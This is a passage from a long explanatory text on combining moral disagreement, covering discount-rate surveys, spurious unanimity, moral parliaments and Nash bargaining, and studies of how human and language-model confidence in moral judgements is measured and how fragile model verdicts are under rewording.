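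Suppose two advisers both expect growth of 1 per cent. One hardly discounts future well-being but strongly dislikes benefiting the rich at the expense of the poor, so she sets *d* at 0.1 per cent and *e* at 1.9. The other sets *d* at 1 per cent and *e* at 1. Both recommend a discount rate of 2 per cent. If they then learn that growth will be 2 per cent, their rates become 3.9 and 3 per cent, and the same $1 million counts for about $22,000 on the first adviser's view and $52,000 on the second's. A minister told only that her advisers agreed on 2 per cent would not have expected them to disagree when the growth forecast changed.

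In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues looked for divisions of this kind among economists. They searched 103 leading journals and found 627 people who had written about discounting. In 2014, 197 of them responded, including 185 who gave numbers. The survey asked each expert for *d*, *e*, *g*, a forecast of the risk-free interest rate, a recommended discount rate, and the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending.

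The recommended rates ran from 0 to 10 per cent, with a median of 2 per cent, but 77 per cent of the experts included 2 per cent in their acceptable range. They agreed much less about pure time preference. The most common answer was 0, but the median was 0.5 per cent, the mean 1.1 per cent and the highest 8 per cent.

Even an expert's own values for *d*, *e* and *g* usually did not explain the rate she recommended. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's answers into the formula, the result matched her recommendation in only 36 cases. The median result was 3 per cent, while the median recommendation was 2 per cent. Some experts wrote that they had recommended a lower rate because growth is uncertain or because natural goods will become scarcer. Others had recommended a higher rate because public money could earn more elsewhere.

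Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers who had published on discounting. Of the 46 they found, 29 replied. Only 15 gave any numbers, and each numerical question received between 10 and 14 answers. The mean recommended discount rate was 2.27 per cent in both professions. The philosophers gave lower values for pure time preference, with a median of 0, and thought governments should put more weight on justice towards future generations relative to market returns (78.5 per cent on average, against 61.5 per cent for economists). Only 11 philosophers recommended a rate, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two professions' recommended rates.

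Nesje and colleagues entered each profession's median *d* and *e* into a model of the economy and the climate. The medians were 0.075 per cent and 1.25 for the ten philosophers who had given both values, and 0.5 per cent and 1 for the economists. The best policies were almost identical. The damage from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 came to $219 with the philosophers' medians and $227 with the economists', and both policies limited warming to about 1.4°C by the end of the century. The philosophers' lower time preference favours doing more for the future, but this is roughly offset by their greater aversion to inequality, which favours doing less for descendants who will be richer.

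Growth varies over time in the model, but the simple formula shows how far the cancelling depends on it.

| Expected growth | *d* = 0.1, *e* = 1.9 | *d* = 1, *e* = 1 | Median philosopher | Median economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1% | −1.8% | 0% | −1.2% | −0.5% |
| 0% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 1.7% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

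The median philosopher and the median economist agree exactly if the economy grows at 1.7 per cent, which is also the economists' average forecast. They disagree most if it shrinks, a possibility that one philosopher in the survey took seriously because of climate change.

The "median philosopher" is also a statistical construction, since none of the ten held that pair of values. Three set *d* at 0 and *e* at 2. With those values, the model puts the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $112, about half as much, and lets warming reach 1.8°C. Another philosopher wanted *e* to be 0 for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate change, and 1.5 for everything else, a view that no single value can express. Several objected to the whole framework because it leaves out rights and duties.

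The reasons behind the recommended discount rates also matter to anyone who wants to combine them. If one expert recommends 1 per cent and another 3, the average rate is 2 per cent, and $1 million in a century is worth $138,000 today. The economist Martin Weitzman averaged present values instead. Here those are $370,000 and $52,000, and their average of $211,000 corresponds to a rate of about 1.6 per cent. Drupp and colleagues cite work by Freeman and Groom showing that the appropriate weighting depends on whether the experts disagree about values or are uncertain about forecasts, which a list of recommended rates does not show.

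### When people agree because they disagree twice

Welfare economists usually accept the *Pareto principle*, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that the principle ignores why people agree. He calls it *spurious unanimity* when people share a preference but not their reasons for it.

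In Mongin's example, a bridge could link a poor country with old traditions to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. One group of citizens expects the bridge to bring a flood of foreign goods, people and techniques, and hopes these will sweep away a way of life it considers backward. The rest value that way of life and expect only a little extra trade, which will make life more convenient without disturbing it. All of them want the bridge, and an international organisation will pay for it if they agree. Mongin argues that the organisation should not treat their unanimity as a reason to pay.

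Suppose a moderniser thinks there is a 0.8 probability of a flood of foreign goods. She scores the bridge at +10 if the flood comes and −10 if it doesn't, because a little extra comfort would only prolong the old way of life. Her expected score is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. A traditionalist puts the probability at 0.2 and has the opposite values, so his expected score is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 10, which is also 6. If the organisation averages their probabilities and their values, it gets a probability of 0.5 and a value of 0 whether or not the flood comes. The bridge's expected score is then 0, even though both people score it at 6.

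The trouble would arise with any shared probability, not just 0.5. If the two agreed on a probability *p*, the moderniser's expected score would be 20*p* − 10 and the traditionalist's 10 − 20*p*. These add up to zero, so what one expects to gain the other expects to lose. They both want the bridge only because they disagree about the facts as well as about values, much as two people can both be glad to take opposite sides of a bet. The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

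If building the bridge also leaves each of them 1 unit worse off, both still expect to gain 5, but together they are certain to lose 2. This is the clearest case against treating unanimity as binding, because an outsider can see that the bridge is a net loss without knowing whose forecast is right. But she must assume that 10 units for one person matter as much as 10 for the other. Someone who rejects such comparisons can still say that one of the two will be disappointed, but not that the loss outweighs the gain.

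Mongin's own argument, which does not rely on adding up scores, is that a social planner needs reasons for ranking one option above another, and that a bare preference is not a reason. If she may use only what the citizens provide, her reasons must come from theirs. Here their reasons conflict and she has no principle for deciding between them, so their shared preference commits her neither to building the bridge nor to refusing.

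A defender of the Pareto principle could reply that refusing to build the bridge would be paternalistic. Every citizen has thought about it and wants it, and an organisation that relied on averages would overrule them all on the basis of beliefs and values that none of them holds. This reply has some force when people are spending their own money and accept the risk of being wrong, but less when an outside body is asked to treat their agreement as evidence that the project is worthwhile. Mongin also separates the Pareto principle from the democratic principle that what citizens jointly decide should be carried out. A vote for the bridge might give their government authority to build it, even though their preferences would not show that building it was a good idea.

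These cases are not rare. Mongin shows that in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, two people whose probabilities differ, and who rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, will be spuriously unanimous about infinitely many possible choices. Such a choice can be built from an event that the first person thinks more likely than not and the second thinks less likely than not. An act that produces the first person's favoured outcome if the event happens, and the second person's if it does not, will appeal to both.

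A related theorem supports his conclusion. Suppose the planner and all the citizens maximise expected utility, and the citizens differ in both beliefs and values. Under some technical conditions, a planner who respects every unanimous strict preference must copy one citizen's probabilities or one citizen's values. If she must also respect unanimous indifference, and the preferences of some citizens when the rest are indifferent, no consistent ranking exists.

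Treating unanimity as binding only when people agree on both the probabilities and the values avoids the theorem, but Mongin gives an example to show that even unanimous judgements of probability may not be binding. An urn contains a few white balls and many black ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer who has seen neither ball asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is likely to be even, counting zero as even.

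Averaging people's probabilities can lose what their evidence shows when combined. Suppose two people each independently draw a ball that has a one in ten chance of being white, and each sees only their own. Someone who draws white gives a probability of 0.1 that the number of white balls drawn is even, because the other person would have to draw white too. Someone who draws black gives 0.9. If both report 0.1, the average is 0.1, but an observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. The two people would also work this out and change their answers if they heard each other's reports. This example concerns facts, but a chair who collects only her colleagues' levels of confidence runs the same risk whenever they reached them through different evidence or arguments.

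The climate advisers' agreement on a discount rate is less fragile than the citizens' agreement on the bridge. If the citizens came to share a forecast, one group would turn against the bridge unless the shared probability were exactly 0.5. The two advisers already share a forecast, and each could learn the other's reasons without changing her recommendation. They will agree as long as both expect growth of 1 per cent.

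### Can it be right to reject what every theory prefers?

*Weak Pareto* for moral theories requires that if every theory under consideration scores one option above another, the overall ranking also places that option higher. Maximising expected choiceworthiness satisfies this because an option that scores higher on every theory also has a higher weighted average score. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a good procedure should sometimes violate it.

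One approach to artificial agents that act on behalf of a divided population treats the credence in a theory as the share of people who endorse it. In an example of this approach, a small firefighting robot can save either the insulin in one room of a burning hospital or an unconscious patient in another. The country is under a blockade, and if it continues, many diabetics may die without the insulin. The robot has too little time and computing power to predict this well.

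Szabo and Modgil therefore replace the single credence in each theory with a separate credence for each action. They give every pair of action and theory a reliability between 0 and 1, multiply it by the original credence in the theory, and rescale the results for each action so that they add up to 1. A theory loses influence over the assessment of an action if applying it to that action depends on calculations that the robot can't do well.

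Suppose 60 per cent of the population favours act utilitarianism, which judges each act directly by its consequences. Under this theory, the left-hand room scores 1 and the right-hand room scores 0. The other 40 per cent favours two-level utilitarianism, under which people follow rules where they exist and calculate consequences where they don't. Under this second theory, the left-hand room scores 4, by calculation, and the right-hand room scores 3, because the theory includes a rule to save lives. The left-hand room scores higher under both theories.

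The three scores that rest on calculation have a reliability of 0.1, and the one that rests on the rule has a reliability of 1. For the left-hand room, both credences shrink by the same factor and rescaling restores them to 0.6 and 0.4, so its expected score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. For the right-hand room, the credences become 0.06 and 0.4, or about 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling, so its expected score is about 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot should therefore go right, although both theories score the left-hand room higher. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen under any rule that meets two conditions. Changes in context must be able to produce any set of credences, and the rule must be able to rank an option first whenever one theory scores it higher than some theory scores its rival.

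They describe the reversal as a form of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. In their version of a well-known case, every department at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a larger share of its female applicants than of its male applicants, yet the university as a whole admitted a larger share of men. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to enter. In the robot's case, the theories correspond to departments and the rooms to men and women. The left-hand room does better on each theory, but its average gives more weight to the theory with low scores. They conclude that the violation exposes the limits of methods that ignore context and is not a fault.

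The Berkeley comparison could equally well support the opposite conclusion, that we should trust the theories' separate verdicts and suspect the combined score. Berkeley's overall admissions figures were misleading about how departments treated women, and the university had to look at each department separately to find out.

There is also a technical problem with using separate credences for each action, because the choice then depends on where a theory puts its zero, which normally makes no difference. Adding 1 to both of act utilitarianism's scores doesn't change what the theory implies, but the left-hand room then scores 2.8 and the right-hand room about 2.74, so the robot should go left.

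The robot does have a good reason to hesitate, since both theories rely on the same poor forecast. But it can account for this without changing anyone's moral credence. If it thinks the blockade may well end soon, it should lower the insulin's expected value on each theory. Once the left-hand room's score under two-level utilitarianism falls below 3, that theory favours the patient and the theories are no longer unanimous. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that agents ought to adjust credences their way, and their formalism remains a useful warning that support measured in simplified scenarios may not carry over to a real fire.

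### Letting the parties bargain

Another response to disagreement is to give each view a representative before combining the views. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord have developed this idea as the *moral parliament*. A person unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament in which each delegate represents one theory, and each theory gets seats in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she does what they decide.

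Under ordinary majority voting, the delegates for a theory with 51 per cent of the seats could win every vote and ignore the other delegates. Newberry and Ord prefer *proportional chances voting*, in which an option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the vote. Delegates in the minority then always have some chance of winning, which gives them something to trade.

Suppose the drug committee again has credence 0.7 in T1 (total benefit) and 0.3 in T2 (a special claim for the sickest). It faces two decisions. Winning the first is worth 1 unit to T1's delegates and 9 to T2's, and winning the second is worth 9 to T1's and 1 to T2's. If they vote on each decision separately, and each side's chance of winning equals its credence, T1's delegates can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7 units and T2's can expect 3. If T1's delegates give way on the first decision and T2's give way on the second, each side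 gets 9. Under majority rule, T1's delegates would win both votes and get 10, so they would have no reason to make the deal.

A parliament of this kind takes account of stakes without a common scale for comparing them across sides, because each side's delegates only need to know which of their own concerns matter most. It also limits fanaticism, because a theory gets no extra seats for assigning an enormous score to some outcome. The theory's delegates will still trade away everything else for influence over that outcome.

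The parliament's main weakness is that its result depends on the rules of negotiation and on which decisions the delegates consider together. When there is only one vote and no possible compromise, the delegates have nothing to trade, and proportional chances voting gives T2 a 0.3 chance of deciding the matter. Someone who thinks T2 is probably false may not want to take that chance. The person running the parliament must also imagine the negotiations, and may imagine them going the way she already wanted.

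Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt make the bargaining precise by using the mathematics of negotiation. A standard solution, named after John Nash, starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each party would get if talks failed. It then measures each party's gain over that point, raises the gain to the power of the party's bargaining weight, and multiplies the results. With the committee's credences as weights, the best option is the one with the highest value of

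(gain on T1)^0.7 × (gain on T2)^0.3.

Suppose that without agreement neither drug gets funded, which scores 0 on both theories. Funding only A gives gains of 10 and 0, so the product is 0, and funding only B also gives a product of 0. A split that scores 9 on both theories gives a product of 81, so the committee should choose the split. Multiplying all of T2's scores by five also multiplies every product by five, so the choice stays the same. The method therefore needs no exchange rate between theories, but for the same reason the committee can't take into account, within a single decision, that more is at stake on T2.

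If the funding cannot be split, both products are 0 and the method does not select either A or B unless the committee may use a lottery. With a lottery, the method gives A a 0.7 chance of being funded, whether B's lead on T2 is 10 or 50.

The disagreement point can matter as much as the credences. Suppose the committee can divide its budget in any proportion, and each theory's score is 10 times the share that goes to its favoured drug. If nobody gets anything when talks fail, 70 per cent of the budget should go to A. But suppose instead that, without a deal, half the budget would still go to B, as it does now, and the other half would go unspent. T2 would then score 5 even without a deal, and the product is highest when only 35 per cent goes to A. The members are as confident in T1 as before, and have changed only their assumption about what happens if they fail to agree. There is a fact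 about what would happen if a real committee failed to agree, but nobody knows what a breakdown in talks would be for theories in one person's head.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the Nash product with the simple sum as ways of dividing benefits between groups of people. In one scenario, a health department chooses between two proposals for reducing the cost of a medical visit. The first saves one group $1 per visit and two other groups $101 each, while the second saves each group $51. The groups are equally large, so the first proposal has the higher sum (203 versus 153), but the second has the higher product (132,651 versus 10,201). The researchers generated many such scenarios and asked online participants to choose the best compromise, sometimes with the help of charts. When the sum and the product favored different options, participants strongly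 preferred the one with the higher product.

The wording may have encouraged this, since a person asked for the best compromise might look for an option that leaves nobody out, even if she would choose the larger total when asked which proposal was best. Moore and colleagues report that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prefer the sum because they think the product is too conservative. In the medical example, a planner who uses the product gives up $50 of total savings per set of visits so that one group gets more than a token benefit. Whether that is too cautious depends on whether the parties are groups of patients, who can complain of being passed over, or theories that one person is unsure about.

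### When agreement on the verdict is enough

Groups would decide very little if they had to agree on their reasons first. In the 1990s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended what he called *incompletely theorised agreements*, in which people accept a particular outcome without settling the principles behind it. For example, people can agree to protect an endangered species even if some think we owe something to nature itself, others want to keep ecosystems stable, and others hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

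Sunstein saw agreement on outcomes without agreement on foundations as a strength of courts and of pluralist societies. Judges with many cases to decide lack the time and the ability to settle the foundations of ethics. Such agreements also let people live together without renouncing their deepest commitments, and leave room for their principles to change. A minister who insisted that all her advisers agree on pure time preference before she set a discount rate would never get that agreement, and she would have to use some rate in the meantime.

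His argument and Mongin's conflict less than they seem to, because they apply best to different cases. The defenders of the endangered species can all get what they want from the same policy. If the plant turns out to have no medical use, some of them lose their reason for supporting protection, but protection does not become harmful by their standards. In the bridge case, each group hopes for the outcome the other fears, so the project must disappoint one of them.

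Agreement on a verdict is also safer for a single decision than for a policy applied repeatedly. If the two climate advisers are assessing one flood barrier on a growth forecast that both accept, their different values for *d* and *e* do not affect what the minister should do. But if she writes 2 per cent into official guidance and her successors use it for decades, growth will change and they will not be able to work out a new rate from the guidance. Nesje and colleagues point out that a consensus among experts can still help a government defend its discount rate in court. The stakes are considerable, since New York State raised its estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide from $40 to $125 when it lowered its rate from 3 to 2 per cent.

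The drug committee could follow Sunstein and vote unanimously for option A without debating the nature of justice. But one member might vote for A because it helps more patients, and another because she believes most of those patients are among the sickest. If hospital records later show that these patients are only mildly ill, the first member still has her reason, but the second should switch to B. The members can prepare for this without resolving their moral disagreement by recording, next to each vote, the factual belief it depends on.

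## What do confidence scores on moral questions measure in people and language models?

The chair's 0.7 stands for her credence that option A is better. Researchers who study moral confidence can't observe a credence directly, so they use proxies such as a mark on a rating scale, the tone of a written comment, how often people give the same answer, or the probability that a language model assigns to a word. These proxies can give different results, and factors other than doubt about values affect all of them.

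### Private confidence, expressed confidence and the certainty of a group

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 135 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had posted 54,827 verdicts on these dilemmas. The researchers recruited 2,159 adults, who each read two dilemmas, decided whether the poster was at fault, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale.

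That rating measures private confidence. To measure expressed confidence, Chen and colleagues had a language model classify how certain the writer of each Reddit comment sounded. They defined a group's certainty as the share of comments on one side of the dispute that the model classified as most certain. The model's classifications agreed fairly well with those of experts. The private ratings and the comments came from different people, however, so the study can't show how closely a person's tone matches the confidence they would report in private.

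Private confidence was often high even where opinion was divided. On 105 of the 135 dilemmas, at least 30 per cent of Reddit users took the minority side, yet participants gave the highest possible confidence rating in 55 per cent of their first judgements. Their confidence ratings alone could not have shown how much people disagreed.

Each participant was then randomly assigned to see how Reddit users had split, how certain each side sounded, both, or nothing about other people's views, and then judged the dilemma again. A judgement counted as weakened if the participant changed her verdict or became less confident, and as strengthened if she kept her verdict and became more confident.

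| What participants saw | Judgements that weakened | Judgements that strengthened, where confidence could still rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's views | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side sounded | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How people had split | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Participants' ratings changed mostly according to whether other people agreed with them, even though nobody in the experiment saw a new argument or fact about the dilemma. When participants saw only how other people's verdicts were split, 27.3 per cent of judgements weakened among those in the minority, compared with 7.9 per cent among those in the majority. When they saw only how certain each side sounded, 18.5 per cent weakened if the other side sounded more certain and 5.3 per cent if it did not. These comparisons are less secure than those in the table, because a participant's own verdict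 determined which side she was on.

When participants who saw both kinds of information were in the majority, 11.7 per cent of their judgements weakened if their own side sounded less certain than the other, and 4.0 per cent if it sounded at least as certain. When they were in the minority, the figures were 20.3 and 18.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In a model that took account of the split, judgements tended to weaken less when the people who agreed with the participant were more certain, while the certainty of people who disagreed had no clear effect.

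Private confidence somewhat predicted robustness, with the odds of weakening 46 per cent lower at the top of the scale than at the bottom. But we can't tell whether the people who changed their minds were right to do so. As Chen and colleagues point out, confident allies could help a minority keep either a sound view or a mistaken one. A drug committee that wants to know what its members think should collect their ratings before they see each other's votes, because ratings collected afterwards will partly measure the vote.

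### Reading confidence from a language model

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, so researchers can read a kind of confidence from these probabilities. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, measured this in 32 openly available models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They used scenarios from the Moral Machine, a survey in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each scenario offered two cases, and the researchers compared the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next word after "Case".

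They generated 1,000 scenarios for each of nine moral dimensions, such as sparing more people or fewer, the young or the old, and pedestrians or passengers. To measure uncertainty they used *binary entropy*. If *p* is the probability of one answer, its entropy in bits is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 1 when the two answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. It is still 0.88 when one answer has a probability of 0.7, and it is 0.47 when one has a probability of 0.9.

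Confidence varied more between models than between moral dimensions. Most Gemma models gave one answer a high probability whatever the scenario was about, while Llama models tended to be less decisive throughout. In the Moral Machine data, people strongly prefer to save more lives but have little preference between swerving and staying on course, whereas most of the models were about equally confident on both. A model's confidence is therefore a better guide to which model produced it than to how hard the moral question was.

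Low confidence can also have causes unrelated to morality. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) tested 28 models and found that most were highly uncertain in ambiguous scenarios. But several small models were also uncertain in easy scenarios, which the paper attributes to their failure to follow the instructions. An even split between two answers may therefore mean only that a model has not processed the question properly.

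### What does splitting the entropy show?

Suppose we ask a model the same yes-or-no question many times, altering the model slightly at random before each run, and record its probability of "yes" every time. We can then divide its uncertainty into two parts. *Total entropy* is the entropy of the average probability. *Conditional entropy* is the average of the entropies of the separate runs. *Mutual information* is total entropy minus conditional entropy, and it measures how much the answer depends on which run we look at:

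mutual information = H(average of *p*) − average of H(*p*).

If every run gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5 and total entropy is 1 bit, with all the uncertainty lying within each run. The average and total entropy are the same if half the runs are certain of "yes" and half are certain of "no", but then all the uncertainty lies between runs.

| Probability of "yes" | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
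|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every run | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 in half the runs, 0 in the rest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 in every run | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.9 in half the runs, 0.1 in the rest | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The same arithmetic applies to a committee if we replace runs with members. Mutual information is then 1 for the evenly divided committee whose members are all certain, and 0 for one whose members are all equally torn, even though the average probability for each answer is the same in both.

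Mutual information still doesn't measure disagreement about values. Two members with identical values may give opposite answers because they expect different results from the drug, and this would raise mutual information. The citizens who all wanted the bridge for opposite reasons would have a mutual information of 0, because they gave the same answer. Conditional entropy also doesn't show whether a member's doubt is factual or moral. A language model's runs are random variations of one system, so a disagreement between two runs need not reflect two moral views to reconcile.

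Kwon and colleagues use the same formula but average over scenarios instead of runs, so their mutual information measures how much a model's answer depends on the scenario. For example, a model might always be certain that the car should spare the larger group, which is in Case 1 half the time. Its average probability for Case 1 would be 0.5, so its total entropy and mutual information would both be 1, even though it is certain in every scenario.

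This affects how we should read their main experiment. They used *dropout*, which randomly disables part of a network, to switch off 5 or 10 per cent of the links through which one part of a text influences another. They compared each model's preferences on the nine dimensions with those of people in the Moral Machine survey. With 10 per cent dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to human preferences, seven moved further away and one did not change. One large Llama model's distance from human preferences fell from 0.70 to 0.55. The largest improvement was in a small Qwen model, whose distance fell from 1.81 to 1.30.

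Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing overconfidence brings models closer to human intuitions. However, dropout raised total entropy and mutual information but left conditional entropy almost unchanged, so on average the models were about as decisive in each scenario as before, while their answers varied more between scenarios. A model would show the same pattern if it became less inclined to answer "1" whatever the question. That would be like moving from the third row of the table to the fourth, with scenarios in place of runs. The experiment shows that dropout often moves a model's choices closer to people's, but the entropy figures don't show that the models became more doubtful.

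The Moral Machine figures, which supply the human side of the comparison, measure how much a feature such as age changes the share of people who would spare someone. They don't measure doubt either, because a weak average preference could come from millions of hesitant people or from two confident groups that disagree. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether models should aim to copy human choices, and they warn that a model with higher entropy may give different answers to the same dilemma when it picks its words at random.

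### Can a model's uncertainty predict where people disagree?

A model's uncertainty could help predict where people are likely to disagree, even if it is not itself disagreement. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, tested this on 35,000 tweets, 16,000 Reddit posts and 9,000 arguments. Annotators had marked which moral concerns or values each text expressed. For example, two annotators thought that a tweet calling for humility and compassion in a leader was about care, and one thought it was about fairness. For each text, Falk and Lapesa compared the entropy of the annotators' labels with the entropy of a model's predictions.

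The best results came from RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, trained to reproduce the proportion of annotators who chose each label. The correlation between its entropy and the annotators' was 0.54 for tweets, 0.41 for Reddit posts and 0.25 for arguments, where 1 would mean that the two measures ranked the texts identically. Training the same model only on the majority's label lowered the correlations to 0.51, 0.29 and 0.16. So a model can learn something about where people will disagree, but it misses much of the variation, especially in the arguments.

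However, on the Reddit posts, the models that had learned the annotators' proportions remained uncertain even about texts on which the annotators agreed. Falk and Lapesa trained another model, Flan-T5, on each annotator's label as a separate example, but its entropy had almost no correlation with disagreement about the tweets (0.003).

Features of the texts, such as length, emotional tone and irony, explained 18 per cent of the variation in annotators' disagreement about tweets, 10 per cent for Reddit posts and 3 per cent for arguments. For arguments, the same kinds of features explained 5 to 16 per cent of the variation in the models' uncertainty, so they influenced the models more than the annotators. Annotators disagreed more about longer arguments, but models trained on the majority's label were more certain about them.

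These annotators were deciding which values a text expressed, not what is right. Two people could also choose different labels with complete confidence, or choose the same label as a guess. The datasets don't include annotators' confidence ratings, and Falk and Lapesa recommend collecting them in future, along with information about annotators' backgrounds. Without the ratings, the entropy of the labels can't distinguish a group of unsure people from a group who are sure of different things.

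### Does a consistent verdict survive a change of wording?

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested whether getting the same verdict each time we ask a model the same question is a sign that the verdict is robust. They took 2,939 dilemmas from the forum that Chen and colleagues used and asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault. They then rewrote each dilemma in ways meant to leave the moral conflict unchanged, and also varied how they asked for the verdict.

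They measured consistency by asking each model about 200 of the dilemmas 15 times and calculating the entropy of its verdicts. They scaled the result so that 0 means the same verdict every time and 1 means an even spread over all five possible verdicts. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.04. DeepSeek averaged 0.16, which is roughly the score that one dissenting verdict in 15 would produce.

Small edits to a story, such as different weather, changed 7.5 per cent of the models' verdicts, about the same share as changed when the prompt was repeated without edits. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3 per cent. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5 per cent.

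GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on repeated questions, giving the same verdict all three times in 96 per cent of dilemmas. Yet moving the instructions changed 39 per cent of its verdicts, more than for any other model. Its consistency showed how reliably it would repeat an answer to one exact prompt, but was a poor guide to how it would answer if the prompt were arranged differently. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so these results may not hold for newer ones.

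Consistency was more informative about differences between dilemmas. When a model's entropy on a dilemma was about 0.05, rewording had a 15 to 25 per cent chance of changing the verdict, depending on the model. At an entropy of 0.4, the chance was 35 to 55 per cent. The correlations between entropy and the rate of changed verdicts ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 when the two measures came from separate runs, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71. Repeated questioning can therefore help identify verdicts that rewording would change, but it misses many of them.

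In one dilemma, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which made her anxious. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him. The new sentence changes nothing about what he did, though his self-assurance could be evidence about his character. A reader could not have learned from a confidence score on the original version that the verdict depended on the closing sentence. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports a related effect, in which irrelevant negative material made models choose less moral actions and disapprove more of other people's behaviour.

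The tone of an explanation was an even worse guide to whether a verdict was stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted words such as "clearly" and "perhaps" and found that models' explanations became more assertive when a story was retold from a different point of view, which was also the rewrite that made verdicts least stable. Models that reason at length before answering were not much more stable, changing 19.4 per cent of their verdicts in a similar test. These models seem to recheck their conclusions in hard cases without resolving them. When their reasoning showed signs of rechecking in all three formats, 38 per cent of verdicts agreed across formats, compared with 76 per cent when it showed none in any format.

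The format even affects whether a model gives a verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva presented a dilemma without any instructions, 21 per cent of responses assigned no blame to anyone and gave no verdict, compared with 2 per cent or fewer in two of the formats that asked for one. Allowing a model to abstain may not be enough to make it do so. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people choosing which patient should receive a transplant often declined to decide when the considerations were closely balanced, while models almost never did, even when the task explicitly let them. The fact that a model gives a verdict is therefore weak evidence that the case is clear.

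### The same verdict on different grounds

In a survey of 69 papers, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found that most research on models' ethical abilities checks whether the models' verdicts match people's. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) also compared the reasons for the verdicts. Three people gave a verdict on each of 500 short moral questions from an existing test, and for three of the five types of question they also chose from a list of reasons. Seven models did the same.

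Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88 to 89 per cent of questions. Agreement on reasons was much lower. For questions about duties and excuses, annotators and models could select several moral principles. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between a person and a model as the number of principles both selected divided by the number either selected. The average overlap was 0.235.

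The people overlapped with each other by only 0.265, and people who reach the same verdict often give different reasons, so the models' low overlap with people doesn't by itself show that the models were unusual. The overall pattern of choices is better evidence. When judging excuses, annotators most often called an excuse irrelevant to the duty (38 per cent of cases), while the three commercial models most often called it morally wrong (57 per cent).

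One question asks whether a driver is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators said it was irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. If the driver had said instead that the car was a birthday present, those two annotators' reason would still apply, but the models' would not. Their verdicts could then differ, as the two climate advisers' discount rates did when the growth forecast changed.

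These reasons may not have caused the verdicts. Machidon and colleagues describe them as stated grounds and make no claim about what happens inside a model. The annotators came from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background, and the researchers selected questions that seemed to require moral thought. Their comparison still shows that a model can agree with people nearly as often as they agree with one another while describing the moral problem differently, which a score of 0.889 can't show.

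### Do stated reasons improve decisions?

Confidence scores leave out a lot, so a system could instead describe the sources of its uncertainty. Several recent projects have tried this. Those described below measured the content of the explanations, the behaviour of simulated users, or whether a system followed its own rules, but not whether anyone made better decisions as a result.

Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, wrote a prompt that instructs a model to name a protagonist, list the people affected, trace consequences two steps ahead and state what is uncertain before choosing an action. They tested it on four models with 100 everyday dilemmas. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, up to 31 per cent of responses mentioned at most one affected person, and up to 72 per cent expressed no uncertainty. With the new prompt, the first figure fell below 1 per cent and the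 second to between 1 and 24 per cent. The researchers counted the same features that the prompt asks for, so the result shows that the models largely followed it. A list of affected people could help a reader notice that someone is missing, but it could just as well accompany a choice that the model would have made without it.

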